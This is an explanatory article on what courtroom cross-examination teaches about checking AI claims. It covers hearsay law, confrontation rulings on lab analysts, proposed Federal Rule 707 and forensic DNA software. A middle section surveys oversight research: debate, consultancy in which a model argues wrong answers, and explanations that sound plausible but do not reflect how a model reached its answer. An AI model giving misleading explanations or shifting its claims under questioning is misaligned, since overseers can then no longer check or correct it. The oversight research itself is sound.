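# What courtroom cross-examination teaches about challenging the claims of AI systems

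## What does it take to contest a claim, in court and in AI oversight?

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the side that did not call them, to expose error, bias or falsehood. It is central to trials in the United States, England and other common-law countries, where the opposing parties, not the judge, produce most of the evidence. The rules of evidence developed around this exchange, and so around human witnesses. In Vanderbilt University's *How to cross-examine a machine in court*, the evidence scholar Edward Cheng says the trial system assumes that it needs to test individuals, when sometimes it needs to test a process. Software now interprets DNA samples, GPS receivers record where an arrest took place, and accounting programs track what a business is owed, but none of them can take an oath or answer a lawyer's questions.

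People who supervise AI systems have a similar difficulty. When a system answers a legal question or reports that a computer program has no errors, someone who couldn't work out the answer alone must decide whether to accept it. Researchers have proposed methods for this that resemble a trial, with two systems arguing in front of a judge or one system answering a skeptical questioner. Whether the courtroom offers useful lessons for these methods depends on what makes cross-examination work there, when it does.

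### Why courts distrust untested statements

Suppose a witness testifies that he saw one man shoot another. The jurors were not there and have only his word, which can mislead them in four ways. He may have misperceived the event. *Rationale for Hearsay Rule*, a textbook treatment of the subject, gives the examples of a witness who had a split second to look, stood far away or was not wearing his glasses. His memory may be faulty, because ten years have passed or because he has since absorbed someone else's account. He may be insincere. Or his words may be ambiguous, so that when he says "Jones did it", the jurors think of the wrong Jones.

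Lawyers call these the testimonial dangers, or hearsay dangers. Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), notes that ambiguity also goes by "inarticulateness" and "narration". The committee that drafted the American federal rules, whose notes appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013), counted only perception, memory and narration, and treated sincerity as an aspect of those three. That seems odd, since a liar may have seen and remembered everything perfectly. All four are worth keeping separate because they call for different questions. For example, testing a witness's honesty will not reveal bad eyesight.

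If the eyewitness stays home and his sister testifies to what he told her, the jurors must still rely on his eyesight, memory, honesty and choice of words, but the opposing lawyer can question only the sister. Her testimony is hearsay, which means a statement made out of court and offered to prove that it is true. American courts generally exclude hearsay but admit a great deal of it through exceptions. The drafting committee reasoned that much evidence given under less than ideal conditions is better than much evidence given under ideal ones, and that it would be folly to do without it altogether.

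In criminal cases, the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution also gives defendants the right to face and question the witnesses against them, known as the confrontation right. In *California v. Green* (1970), the US Supreme Court traced this right to an old abuse in which prosecutors proved their cases by reading out affidavits and depositions that magistrates had taken in private, while the accuser never appeared.

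Roth argues that a machine can be programmed to give false output, can give imprecise or ambiguous output, and can misanalyze what it measures. She thinks juries need the means to assess these dangers too, although courts generally hold that a machine does not make hearsay statements.

### The tools of cross-examination

In 1858 Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer in Illinois, defended William "Duff" Armstrong on a murder charge. As Clausing recounts in *People v. Armstrong* (2020), Armstrong had spent an evening drinking heavily at a religious camp meeting and got into a fight with Preston Metzker, who died three days later. The prosecution's main witness, Charles Allen, testified that he saw Armstrong strike Metzker with a weight on a short rope. According to Mental Floss' *How Abraham Lincoln Argued a Murder Trial*, Allen said under Lincoln's questioning that he had been about 150 feet away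 at about eleven at night, and that he could see by the light of the moon, which he placed high in the sky. Lincoln answered with an almanac, which listed the moon as low in the sky and about to set at that hour.

An attack on a witness's credibility is called impeachment, and Lincoln used two of its standard forms. He brought out the limits of Allen's perception (the distance and the dark), and he contradicted Allen with other evidence. Cross-examiners also rely on leading questions, which contain the answer the lawyer wants, such as "You were 150 feet away, weren't you?" These questions give the witness little chance to stray from the point, and they commit the witness to details that other evidence may later contradict.

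The remaining tools are bias and earlier inconsistent statements. Melvin Porter, the chief witness in *California v. Green*, could be challenged on both grounds. Porter was sixteen and had sold marijuana to an undercover officer. In custody four days later, he named Green as his supplier, and a lawyer could argue that he had reason to give the police a name. He told an officer that Green had delivered the drugs in person. At a preliminary hearing, he said that Green had shown him where to pick them up, in the bushes at Green's parents' house. At the trial, he said that he had taken LSD and could not be sure what had happened. A change of story alerts the judge or jury, according to the Supreme Court, that either one of the versions is true or the witness is not worth believing at all, but it does not show which version is true.

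All courts let a lawyer use a witness's earlier inconsistent statement to cast doubt on the witness, but they have disagreed about whether jurors may also treat it as proof of what happened. Federal courts were slow to allow this and did so only if the witness had made the statement under oath at a formal proceeding, as the rules committee explained in a report from U.S. Courts. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that limit with an amendment effective December 1, 2026. An unsworn earlier statement can now count as proof if the witness testifies and the other side can ask about it.

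Besides questioning, these tools require an oath, disclosure, and a judge or jury who watches the exchange. The oath discourages lying because witnesses can be punished for perjury, though the drafting committee suspected that swearing witnesses had lost some of its force over the years. Disclosure, the handing over of records to the other side before trial, matters at least as much, because a lawyer cannot confront a witness with a police interview that the police have withheld. Roth notes that the federal Jencks Act therefore makes prosecutors hand over earlier statements by the witnesses they call. The judge or jury can observe the witness's demeanor, which courts have traditionally believed to be informative, and can hear an evasive answer right after the plain question.

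John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a standard American treatise on evidence, called cross-examination "beyond doubt the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Judges have quoted the phrase ever since, including in *California v. Green*, and the law professor Jules Epstein observes that they still treat cross-examination as both necessary and sufficient for a wide range of evidence. The drafting committee was less confident, describing the method's effectiveness as a "belief, or perhaps hope". *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a reply to an article by Cheng and Alexander Nunn, goes further and suggests that questioning a sincere eyewitness may be dramatic but achieve nothing. If the witness picked the defendant from a set of photographs, the jury would probably learn more from a video of the procedure and from an expert on how such identifications go wrong. Researchers have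 used mock jurors to test whether Wigmore's praise is deserved.

### The overseer's problem

An overseer is the person or weaker AI system that must accept or reject an AI system's claim. The system may know more than the overseer because it has read more or calculated further, and there would be little need for it if the overseer could redo its work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that a method of oversight has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

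Asking the system to explain itself, the natural first step, helps less than one would hope. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) cite research showing that a language model's explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. They conclude that the overseer should check the content of an explanation but not treat it as a report of what happened inside the model.

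Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) expected it to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. They recommended testing methods on problems where the model knows more than the participants and experts know more than the model, so that the experts can judge afterwards whether the oversight worked.

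Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They added that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply believed the consultant would do no better than chance. Some later experiments drop this feature. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a version in which the model does not have to argue for a wrong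 answer, which makes the comparison with debate fairer.

In direct questioning, the overseer asks one system about its own claim, and the system has no assigned side or opponent. Most chatbot users already do this when they doubt an answer. Bowman and colleagues call it plain model interaction, and it includes probing for inconsistencies and comparing several answers to the same question.

Direct questioning looks the most like cross-examination, but the work is divided differently. In court, a lawyer who has studied the file and is motivated to find weak points in the testimony asks the questions, and the jurors judge the answers. In debate, the opposing AI system does the lawyer's job. In consultancy and direct questioning, the overseer has to both ask the questions and judge the answers, usually while knowing less about the subject than the AI system.

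### Five conditions for a contestable claim

Courts and AI laboratories use different vocabularies, so some common measure is useful. This reference uses the term *contestable claim* for a claim that meets five conditions. The list is the reference's own working tool and comes from neither evidence law nor AI research:

1. The claim is definite.
2. The records behind it are available to the challenger.
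3. The challenger can test the system that made it.
4. The challenge reaches a judge who can follow it.
5. A successful challenge changes the outcome.

Armstrong's trial shows why the first requirement is a definite claim. If Allen had said only that the night was light enough, the almanac would have done him much less harm. Lincoln got him to commit to a high moon at a particular hour, which could be looked up. An AI system that adjusts its answer with each question without saying so gives the overseer no fixed claim to refute. Zhang and colleagues therefore hold the claim fixed throughout the review, while the system supplies whatever details the overseer requests. In their scheme, a question that only asks for clarification can guide later checks but does not count as evidence.

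Lincoln's record was a public almanac, but the records behind a software result, such as the input data, error logs and source code, usually belong to the vendor or the opposing party. Cheng complains that courts admit routine business records without giving anyone a real chance to find out whether, say, the accounting software had a bug. Irving and colleagues make the same point about debate, using a coin flip as an example. Two debaters, however skilled, cannot usefully argue over whether the coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

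Testing means running the system on cases with known answers or on altered versions of the case at issue. Roth suggests that parties should be able to run a program before trial with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert. A test is useful only if it has a known chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that an AI system labels free of conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy 100 requirements and violates one, an organizer who checks a single requirement at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the violation. Checking ten different requirements raises the chance to 10 percent, so a schedule that passes all ten could easily still be wrong. Choosing at random prevents the system from directing the organizer to requirements that the schedule meets.

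The almanac was also easy to understand, but technical evidence often is not. LSU Law's *Cross-Examination* observes that the theory of adversarial questioning assumes lawyers who know the subject well enough to recognize the truth. The judge has to recognize it too, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a check may be trivial for a computer but exceed a person's attention or expertise. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it, so even a judge who follows every step can come away with the wrong impression.

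The jury acquitted Armstrong, but it is hard to say how much the almanac contributed, because Lincoln also gave a moving closing speech. Zhang and colleagues leave less to the judge's discretion. The overseer rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, or if the allotted rounds run out before enough checks have passed. This gives a challenge force, but every extra check is another opportunity for a tired reviewer to make a mistake and reject a true claim. If the system always responds adequately and the reviewer carries out each check correctly 95 percent of the time, a review of ten checks guarantees only about a 60 percent chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of accepting a true claim.

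## Why can courts not cross-examine a machine, and what do they use instead?

A criminal defendant in the United States can usually insist on questioning the laboratory analyst who tested the evidence, but has no equivalent right to challenge the analyst's instrument. The Supreme Court developed the right to question analysts between 2004 and 2024, in cases about human statements, and lower courts have held that it does not cover a machine's own output. At most, the defendant gets a ruling from the judge on whether the method behind the output is reliable enough for the jury to hear about it.

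### The right to question the analyst

Until 2004, courts could admit an absent witness's statement against a defendant if a judge found it reliable. At Michael Crawford's trial in Washington State for stabbing a man, prosecutors used this rule to play the jury a recording of his wife's statement to the police. She did not testify, because state law generally kept one spouse from testifying against the other without consent. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court sided with Crawford and dropped the reliability test for "testimonial" statements, which are roughly those made for use as evidence, such as affidavits and answers to police questioning. As a rule, prosecutors can now use such a statement only if the witness testifies, or if the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Constitution prescribes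 cross-examination as the way to assess reliability. He compared skipping cross-examination because testimony is obviously reliable to skipping a jury trial because a defendant is obviously guilty.

Five years later the Court applied the rule to laboratories. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), prosecutors had used sworn certificates from state analysts to prove that a substance was cocaine, but none of the analysts testified. Massachusetts argued that neutral scientific testing didn't need the same scrutiny as an accuser's story. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four, reasoning that cross-examination can expose an incompetent analyst as well as a dishonest one. The defendant did not know which tests the analysts had run, or whether interpreting the results took skills they might have lacked.

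*Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) dealt more directly with a machine's output, a blood-alcohol figure used as evidence in Donald Bullcoming's drunk-driving trial. The figure came from a gas chromatograph, which separates and measures the chemicals in a sample. The analyst who had run the test was on unpaid leave, so the state called a colleague who knew the instrument but hadn't watched the test. New Mexico's highest court accepted this because it thought the analyst had only copied down the machine's number. The US Supreme Court disagreed, again by five to four, because the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal intact, that its number matched the paperwork and that he had followed the protocol. His colleague could not answer questions about any of this or explain why the analyst was on leave.

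The majority gave the example of an officer who reads a speed off a radar gun and writes it in a report. A second officer cannot testify to that number in the first one's place, however well the second understands radar. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who supplied one of the five votes, pointed out that New Mexico had not tried to introduce a bare printout from the instrument in the case. The Court left open whether it could have done so.

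In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the chemist who had tested Jason Smith's suspected drugs no longer worked at the laboratory, so another analyst read her notes and gave what the state called his own independent opinion. The Supreme Court reasoned that the notes supported his opinion only if they were true, so the jury was in effect hearing them as proof. The Court left the state courts to decide whether the notes were testimonial.

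The decision left some doubt about whether an expert may rely on an absent colleague's report without describing its contents to the jury. Lower courts have split, and most seem to forbid it, according to Judge Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Furman chairs the committee, which drafts amendments to the federal evidence rules. The committee decided to leave the rule on experts' sources alone for now because the Supreme Court seems likely to settle the question.

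### Why the right stops at the machine

All of these cases concern something a person said or wrote. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so a machine's output cannot be hearsay, and the courts of appeals have mostly read the confrontation right the same way. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit considered a blood test that had found alcohol and the drug PCP. The laboratory's director testified about the results, but the technicians who had run the instruments did not. The court held that the raw data came from the machines, not the technicians. Asking the technicians whether the blood contained PCP would not have helped, because they knew only the instruments' readings.

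*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), from the Ninth Circuit, shows how small the difference can be between a person's statement and a machine's output. Border agents had arrested the defendant near the Mexican border and charged him with re-entering the country illegally. He said the agents had strayed into Mexico. One agent had recorded her position with a GPS receiver, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border. The court said that a tack placed and labeled by hand would be hearsay, but one the program placed automatically after someone typed in the coordinates would not. The judges typed in the coordinates themselves, got an identical tack, and concluded that the program had placed the one shown to the jury.

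This experiment answered the legal question of who had placed the tack, but it did not show that the tack was in the right spot, which was the defendant's concern. The court accepted that a machine can malfunction or be tampered with, but it treated this as a matter for the authentication rules, which the defendant had not invoked.

A defendant's rights can therefore depend on how a number was recorded. If an officer copies a radar reading into a report, someone must answer questions about it, but if the device prints or transmits the same reading automatically, there may be no one to question. A badly calibrated device would be wrong in both cases. The cases make sense as rulings about technicians, who could add little to a printout, but they are less convincing as a reason to leave the machine untested.

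The rules committee reasons that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That doesn't quite follow, because nobody can cross-examine a dead or missing person either, and the law excludes what that person said unless an exception applies. A chatbot, unlike a gas chromatograph, can reply to a lawyer, but this doesn't help much because the reply would be another output that needs checking.

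### Testing the machine by other means

In *Machine Testimony*, Roth traces misleading output to sources such as the programmer's assumptions, the data an operator enters and the condition of the device. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Cross-examining the operator may well uncover a typing mistake, but the operator probably knows nothing about the code. Roth also argues that some machines should count as witnesses against a defendant under the Sixth Amendment. The defendant would then be entitled to attack the machine's credibility by any available means, even without cross-examination.

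Cheng and Nunn start from the evidence rather than the Constitution. When a standardized process produces a result, they would have the parties examine the process, including its records and error rate, instead of the employee on duty. This seems right for much laboratory work, since an analyst who has tested hundreds of similar samples is unlikely to remember one of them. But *Bullcoming* is a difficult case for their view. The analyst's unpaid leave may have been irrelevant, or he may have been in trouble for careless work, and the defendant could not learn which from the laboratory's overall error rate.

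Critics have also questioned whether process evidence and witness evidence are so different. In the photo identification that *Beyond Cross-Examination* discusses, a person gives the evidence, but the most useful information is about the procedure the police followed. If the critics are right, it is better to ask what could have gone wrong and which tool would reveal it, whether a person or a machine made the claim.

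Some scholars reach a similar conclusion by reading the confrontation right as more than a right to cross-examine. In their view, it also includes a fair chance to obtain information about an accuser and to contradict the accuser with other evidence, both of which are possible with a machine. But the Sixth Amendment gives defendants a right to confront "witnesses", so this broader reading doesn't help a defendant until a court accepts that the machine, or someone behind it, is a witness.

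Others would require a person to answer for the machine. This would give the lawyers someone to question and make it harder for a party to introduce output that nobody is prepared to defend. But it is not obvious who that person should be. The operator, the programmer and the scientist who validated the system each know different things about it, and there may be nobody who can say why a large AI model gave a particular answer. The state's witness in *Bullcoming* understood the instrument well, but the important questions were about a test he had not seen.

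Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead change the definition of hearsay. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he is worried about non-expert witnesses. No rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbor had told the officer this, the testimony would be hearsay, and Bellin wants AI statements treated the same way. Courts would then use the existing hearsay exceptions to separate good AI statements from bad ones.

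Amending the hearsay rule would close the gap with law that every trial lawyer knows. But many of the hearsay exceptions rest on assumptions about people, such as the assumption that someone who has just had a shock has no time to make up a lie, and it is unclear how a judge would apply them to a language model. The amendment also would not automatically extend the confrontation right, because the Supreme Court has long treated the hearsay rule and that right as overlapping but separate.

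### The reliability test

Federal courts already have a test for human experts that does not depend on cross-examination. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, is based on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. An expert who uses software to reach an opinion must justify the software too, which is why many disputes over DNA programs have taken place under this rule or its state equivalents.

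The test is less certain to apply when no expert testifies. Furman's example is a witness who presents facial recognition results but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Two other rules might cover such a witness, but both are about authentication, which means showing that an item is what the party says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system with evidence that it produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic process in writing, so no witness has to authenticate it in court.

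Authentication normally requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that, say, a screenshot came from Google Earth. It doesn't establish that Google Earth put the tack in the right place. A certificate under Rule 902(13) doesn't establish that either, and the opponent may still object that the information is unreliable. Rule 901(b)(9) is unusual because its text does mention accuracy, and the Ninth Circuit cited it when it treated concerns about machine error as a question of authentication.

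*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, found nineteen federal opinions between January 2020 and April 2026 that discussed authentication under the rule, twelve in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. The party offering the evidence had used the rule in only two of them. More often, the court brought it up, or the opponent argued that the offering party should have used it. Courts found the evidence inadmissible in seven cases and admissible or potentially admissible in twelve, including ten of the seventeen in which the offering party relied on something else.

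Instead, parties usually have a witness who knows where the item came from. Thirteen of the nineteen opinions mentioned this method, which doesn't require anyone to show that the device is accurate. So a machine's output can often reach the jury without anyone testing its accuracy under the rule that the Ninth Circuit relied on. But nineteen opinions is a small sample, and the search could not capture oral rulings or cases in which nobody objected.

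Some courts have applied the accuracy requirement strictly. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. One in New York declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the government's certificate did not show where the information came from or whether it was reliable. The essay treats such rulings as a sign of confusion, because they put a reliability test inside a rule meant for authenticity, and it suggests that little would change if the rule disappeared. The rulings look better from the challenger's side, because in each one a court asked whether a machine was accurate. Without the rule, some other rule would have to prompt that question.

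### Proposed Rule 707

The rules committee began studying AI evidence in 2023 and drafted a new Rule 707 to address the lack of an expert witness. According to a timeline from the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Under the two-sentence draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same content would fall under that rule coming from a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments."

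The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline in February 2026. Three comments supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions, and 27 opposed it.

The term "machine-generated" drew the most criticism. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, commented that even a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The exemption for simple instruments was also unclear, because nobody knew which instruments were simple. Other critics disliked the link to Rule 702. One witness, whose testimony is in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), thought that judges should not have to adapt a vocabulary made for human experts to models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, answered that separate standards would cause trouble whenever an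 expert relied on AI, because both would then apply.

Some opponents feared that the rule would make things worse by giving parties a recognized way to introduce AI evidence without an expert. This was a fair reading of the 2025 text, which required reliability but did not say who had to prove it. At its May 2026 meeting, the committee considered three redrafts. The strictest required an expert at trial, so that there would always be someone to cross-examine. The members preferred the most lenient redraft on this point, which allows exceptions.

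| | Text published in August 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert | Products of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
| Standard | Refers to Rule 702 | Writes out Rule 702's four requirements |
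| Expert | Not required | Ordinarily required to show reliability, with other proof allowed in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice | None in the text | Reasonable notice to the other side |

Even under the redraft, the expert's job is to satisfy the judge, and the evidence may then go to the jury without an expert on the stand. Roth, a guest at the meeting, noted that "providing" an expert need not mean live testimony, since parties sometimes submit an expert's conclusions to the judge in an affidavit.

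The explanatory note that accompanies the redraft says more about how a judge should examine an AI system. Furman lists several questions that the committee expects judges to consider:

- Were the system's inputs and training data suitable for the case at hand?
- Did anyone validate the system in sufficiently similar circumstances?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
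- Have independent evaluators tested it, and can they and the opponent get access to it, for example through a research license?
- Has the opponent received the kind of information that a human expert would have to disclose?

The redraft helps most with two of the five conditions for a contestable claim, access to the records and testing of the system. But these are factors for a judge to weigh, and the redraft gives the opponent no right to any of them. A judge could find that a vendor had refused all outside access and still admit the output because the other evidence of reliability was strong.

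The committee also said that if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should ordinarily find that the party relying on it has failed to show a reliable method. The party can overcome this if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. This is close to what Cheng and Nunn recommend, and it makes sense for AI because an error rate is often easier to obtain than a true explanation. But an error rate is an average, and a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases may be wrong far more often on blurry photographs or unusual mixtures. The requirement of similar circumstances is therefore very important.

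Once the evidence is admitted, the opponent has weaker ways to challenge it than it would have against a human witness. It can present reports, data or its own expert. The committee also suggests impeachment along the lines of Rule 806, which allows a party to attack the credibility of an absent person whose hearsay the jury has heard. The opponent might show that the system earlier gave an inconsistent answer, or that other facts contradict it. This works well for software because the opponent can run the same input twice and show the jury both results, provided it has access to the system. The committee concedes that the lack of cross-examination remains a concern, and it advises judges to consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

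People disagree about whether any of this is necessary. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department told the committee that the department would prefer no Rule 707. In its view, parties are not yet offering AI output without experts, and judges have enough power to deal with them if they do. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished two uses of Cellebrite, a tool for extracting data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert. But if someone then feeds the contents to an AI tool to infer who is connected to whom, the result is an opinion and should get the same scrutiny as a human analyst's. Roth added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a witness with no expertise, without applying Rule 702.

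Prosecutors and defenders naturally differ here, since prosecutors would often offer the evidence. Shapiro's argument gives some reason for patience, but a shortage of published rulings would not show that the problem is rare, because lawyers who see no rule to object under may not object, leaving no ruling to publish.

The committee decided to wait, agreeing unanimously to discuss the redraft with technologists and practicing lawyers in the fall. It would have to publish the new text for another round of comment before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that no version would take effect for more than three years, and the *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date.

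PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) announced that the committee had scheduled its fall meeting for October 15, 2026, in Boston. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers, the question for the accompanying symposium was whether the rule was needed at all. The prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Bellin's abstract goes further and states that the proposal did not survive public comment. That is true of the 2025 text, but it overstates what happened in May, when the committee rewrote the rule and kept it under study. Neither the 2025 text nor the rewritten version is in force.

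### Questioning an expert who relied on ChatGPT

Under both Rule 702 and the redraft of Rule 707, a human expert normally testifies about a machine's output. A 2026 trial in Texas gives some idea of what questioning such an expert can achieve. It arose from a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory, that killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued 3M, among others, alleging that the manufacturer had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M hired an expert named Autenrieth to write a report on its conduct.

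The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition (pretrial questioning under oath) for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) reports that he returned with 350 pages of conversations. He had asked ChatGPT for an "exceptional" report that would defend 3M and, according to 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, show that the company was "0% at fault". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 percent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*.

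3M then tried to have its own expert disqualified, and the plaintiffs took the unusual step of calling him themselves. The jury found 3M 30 percent responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. No one can say how much the ChatGPT evidence contributed to the verdict, since the jury also heard about the gas detection system and the explosion.

The logs discredited Autenrieth about as well as impeachment evidence can. The instruction to clear 3M showed bias, and the question about the pictures suggested that he did not know the equipment he was supposed to assess. The plaintiffs got this from records as much as from clever questions. If he had deleted the conversations, they would have had only a polished report and whatever he chose to say about it.

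The same questions revealed much less about ChatGPT. Autenrieth could testify about what he had typed and whether he had checked the answers, but not about why the program had written one sentence rather than another or how often it makes mistakes about gas detectors. His instruction made the report untrustworthy, but some of its technical statements could still be true. To find out which were, someone had to compare them with the equipment, the maintenance records or the opinion of a competent engineer.

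Other courts have also left an expert's use of AI to cross-examination. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a federal ruling on an expert named Sawyer, whose AI tool had supplied citations to sources that did not exist. The court declined to exclude his opinions because it found his methods otherwise reliable, but said the defense could question him about his failure to check the citations. *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, by Cooper, Harmon and Donato, describes a New York product liability case in which the court allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm his opinion.

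Relying on cross-examination is reasonable for an invented citation, which anyone can expose by looking for the source. It is also reasonable if the expert had a sound basis for the opinion before consulting the chatbot, because the lawyer can ask about that basis. It works badly if the reasoning came from the chatbot and the expert merely adopted the result.

In the 3M case, a more direct test of ChatGPT's contribution would have been to give it the same pictures and documents twice, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to show that 3M was entirely at fault. If its technical conclusions had changed with the instruction, the jury would have had good reason to disregard them. This test does not depend on the expert's memory or honesty, but it requires access to the same version of the model, which the vendor may have replaced by the time of trial.

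## What happened when defendants tried to examine forensic software?

Defendants have been asking for access to forensic software for almost twenty years. They usually want the source code, the instructions programmers write for the computer. Most of the disputes concern programs that interpret DNA, though one of the earliest was about a breath tester. Some defendants got the code, and their experts found problems in it. But code review uncovered fewer of the known faults than defense experts have told judges. People found many of the others by redoing the program's calculations.

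### How software interprets a mixed DNA sample

DNA analysts compare samples at loci, places in the genome where people tend to differ. Everyone has two variants, or alleles, at each locus, one from each parent. A good sample from one person therefore shows at most two alleles per locus, and an analyst can compare it with a suspect's profile by eye. A swab from a gun is harder to interpret because several people may have touched the gun, so their alleles overlap. If they left very little DNA, the test may miss some alleles (drop-out) or pick up stray ones from elsewhere (drop-in).

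Probabilistic genotyping software handles such samples by assigning probabilities to these accidents. An analyst decides which data are usable and estimates how many people contributed, and the program calculates how well different combinations of genetic profiles explain the data. Government scientists in New Zealand and Australia developed STRmix, which 89 American laboratory systems were using by November 2024, according to a brief from the Monmouth County Prosecutor's Office (2025). Its older competitor, TrueAllele, belongs to the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. New York City's medical examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST).

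These programs report a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same evidence:

LR = P(evidence | suspect contributed) ÷ P(evidence | someone else did)

The vertical bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. The program calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies them together, so modest ratios at fifteen loci can produce a figure in the billions.

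Suppose a weak sample comes from one person, and at some locus the test detects only allele 12. The suspect has alleles 12 and 14. If the suspect left the DNA, the test must have detected the 12 and missed the 14. If someone else left it, that person has either two copies of 12, or one copy and another allele that the test missed. Say that 12 makes up a tenth of the alleles in the population. Then 1 percent of people have two copies (0.1 × 0.1) and 18 percent have one (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Ignoring drop-in, the result depends on how often the test misses an allele:

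| | Test misses half of alleles | Test misses 1 percent of alleles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this evidence if the suspect contributed | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |
| Chance of this evidence if someone else did | (0.01 × 0.75) + (0.18 × 0.25) = 0.0525 | (0.01 × 0.9999) + (0.18 × 0.0099) = 0.0118 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.8 | 0.84 |

For the same evidence and suspect, the ratio points toward the suspect if the drop-out rate is high and slightly away if it is low. If ten loci all showed this pattern, the combined ratio would be about six million with the high rate and 0.18 with the low one. Real samples are never so uniform, and real programs estimate drop-out from the data, but the model still greatly affects the result when there is little DNA.

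The ratio is also easy to misread. A ratio of 1,000 does not mean the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than someone else to have left the DNA. If 10,000 people were equally likely to have handled the gun, a ratio of 1,000 for one of them would raise the chance that he handled it from 0.01 percent to about 9 percent. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a Superior Court of New Jersey decision that admitted STRmix results in a murder case, makes this mistake when it explains a ratio of 9,730 as meaning that one man was that many times more likely than an unknown person to have contributed DNA.

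Even specialists have difficulty checking the likelihood ratio a program reports. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues note in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that experts generally recognize no true likelihood ratio to compare a program's answer with, even when a laboratory mixed the sample itself. A validation study can therefore show that a program usually includes the right people and excludes the wrong ones, but it is much less able to show that an answer of ten million should have been ten thousand.

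### New Jersey's breath tester

Draeger's Alcotest 7110 measures breath alcohol with both infrared light and a fuel cell. Twenty drivers charged in Middlesex County, New Jersey, disputed its reliability. The Supreme Court of New Jersey appointed a retired judge to investigate, and after four months of testimony he found the device reliable, although the defense had not yet examined its code. Draeger then joined the case. In an April 2007 order in *State v. Chun*, the court gave the defendants a chance to have the code analyzed at their own expense.

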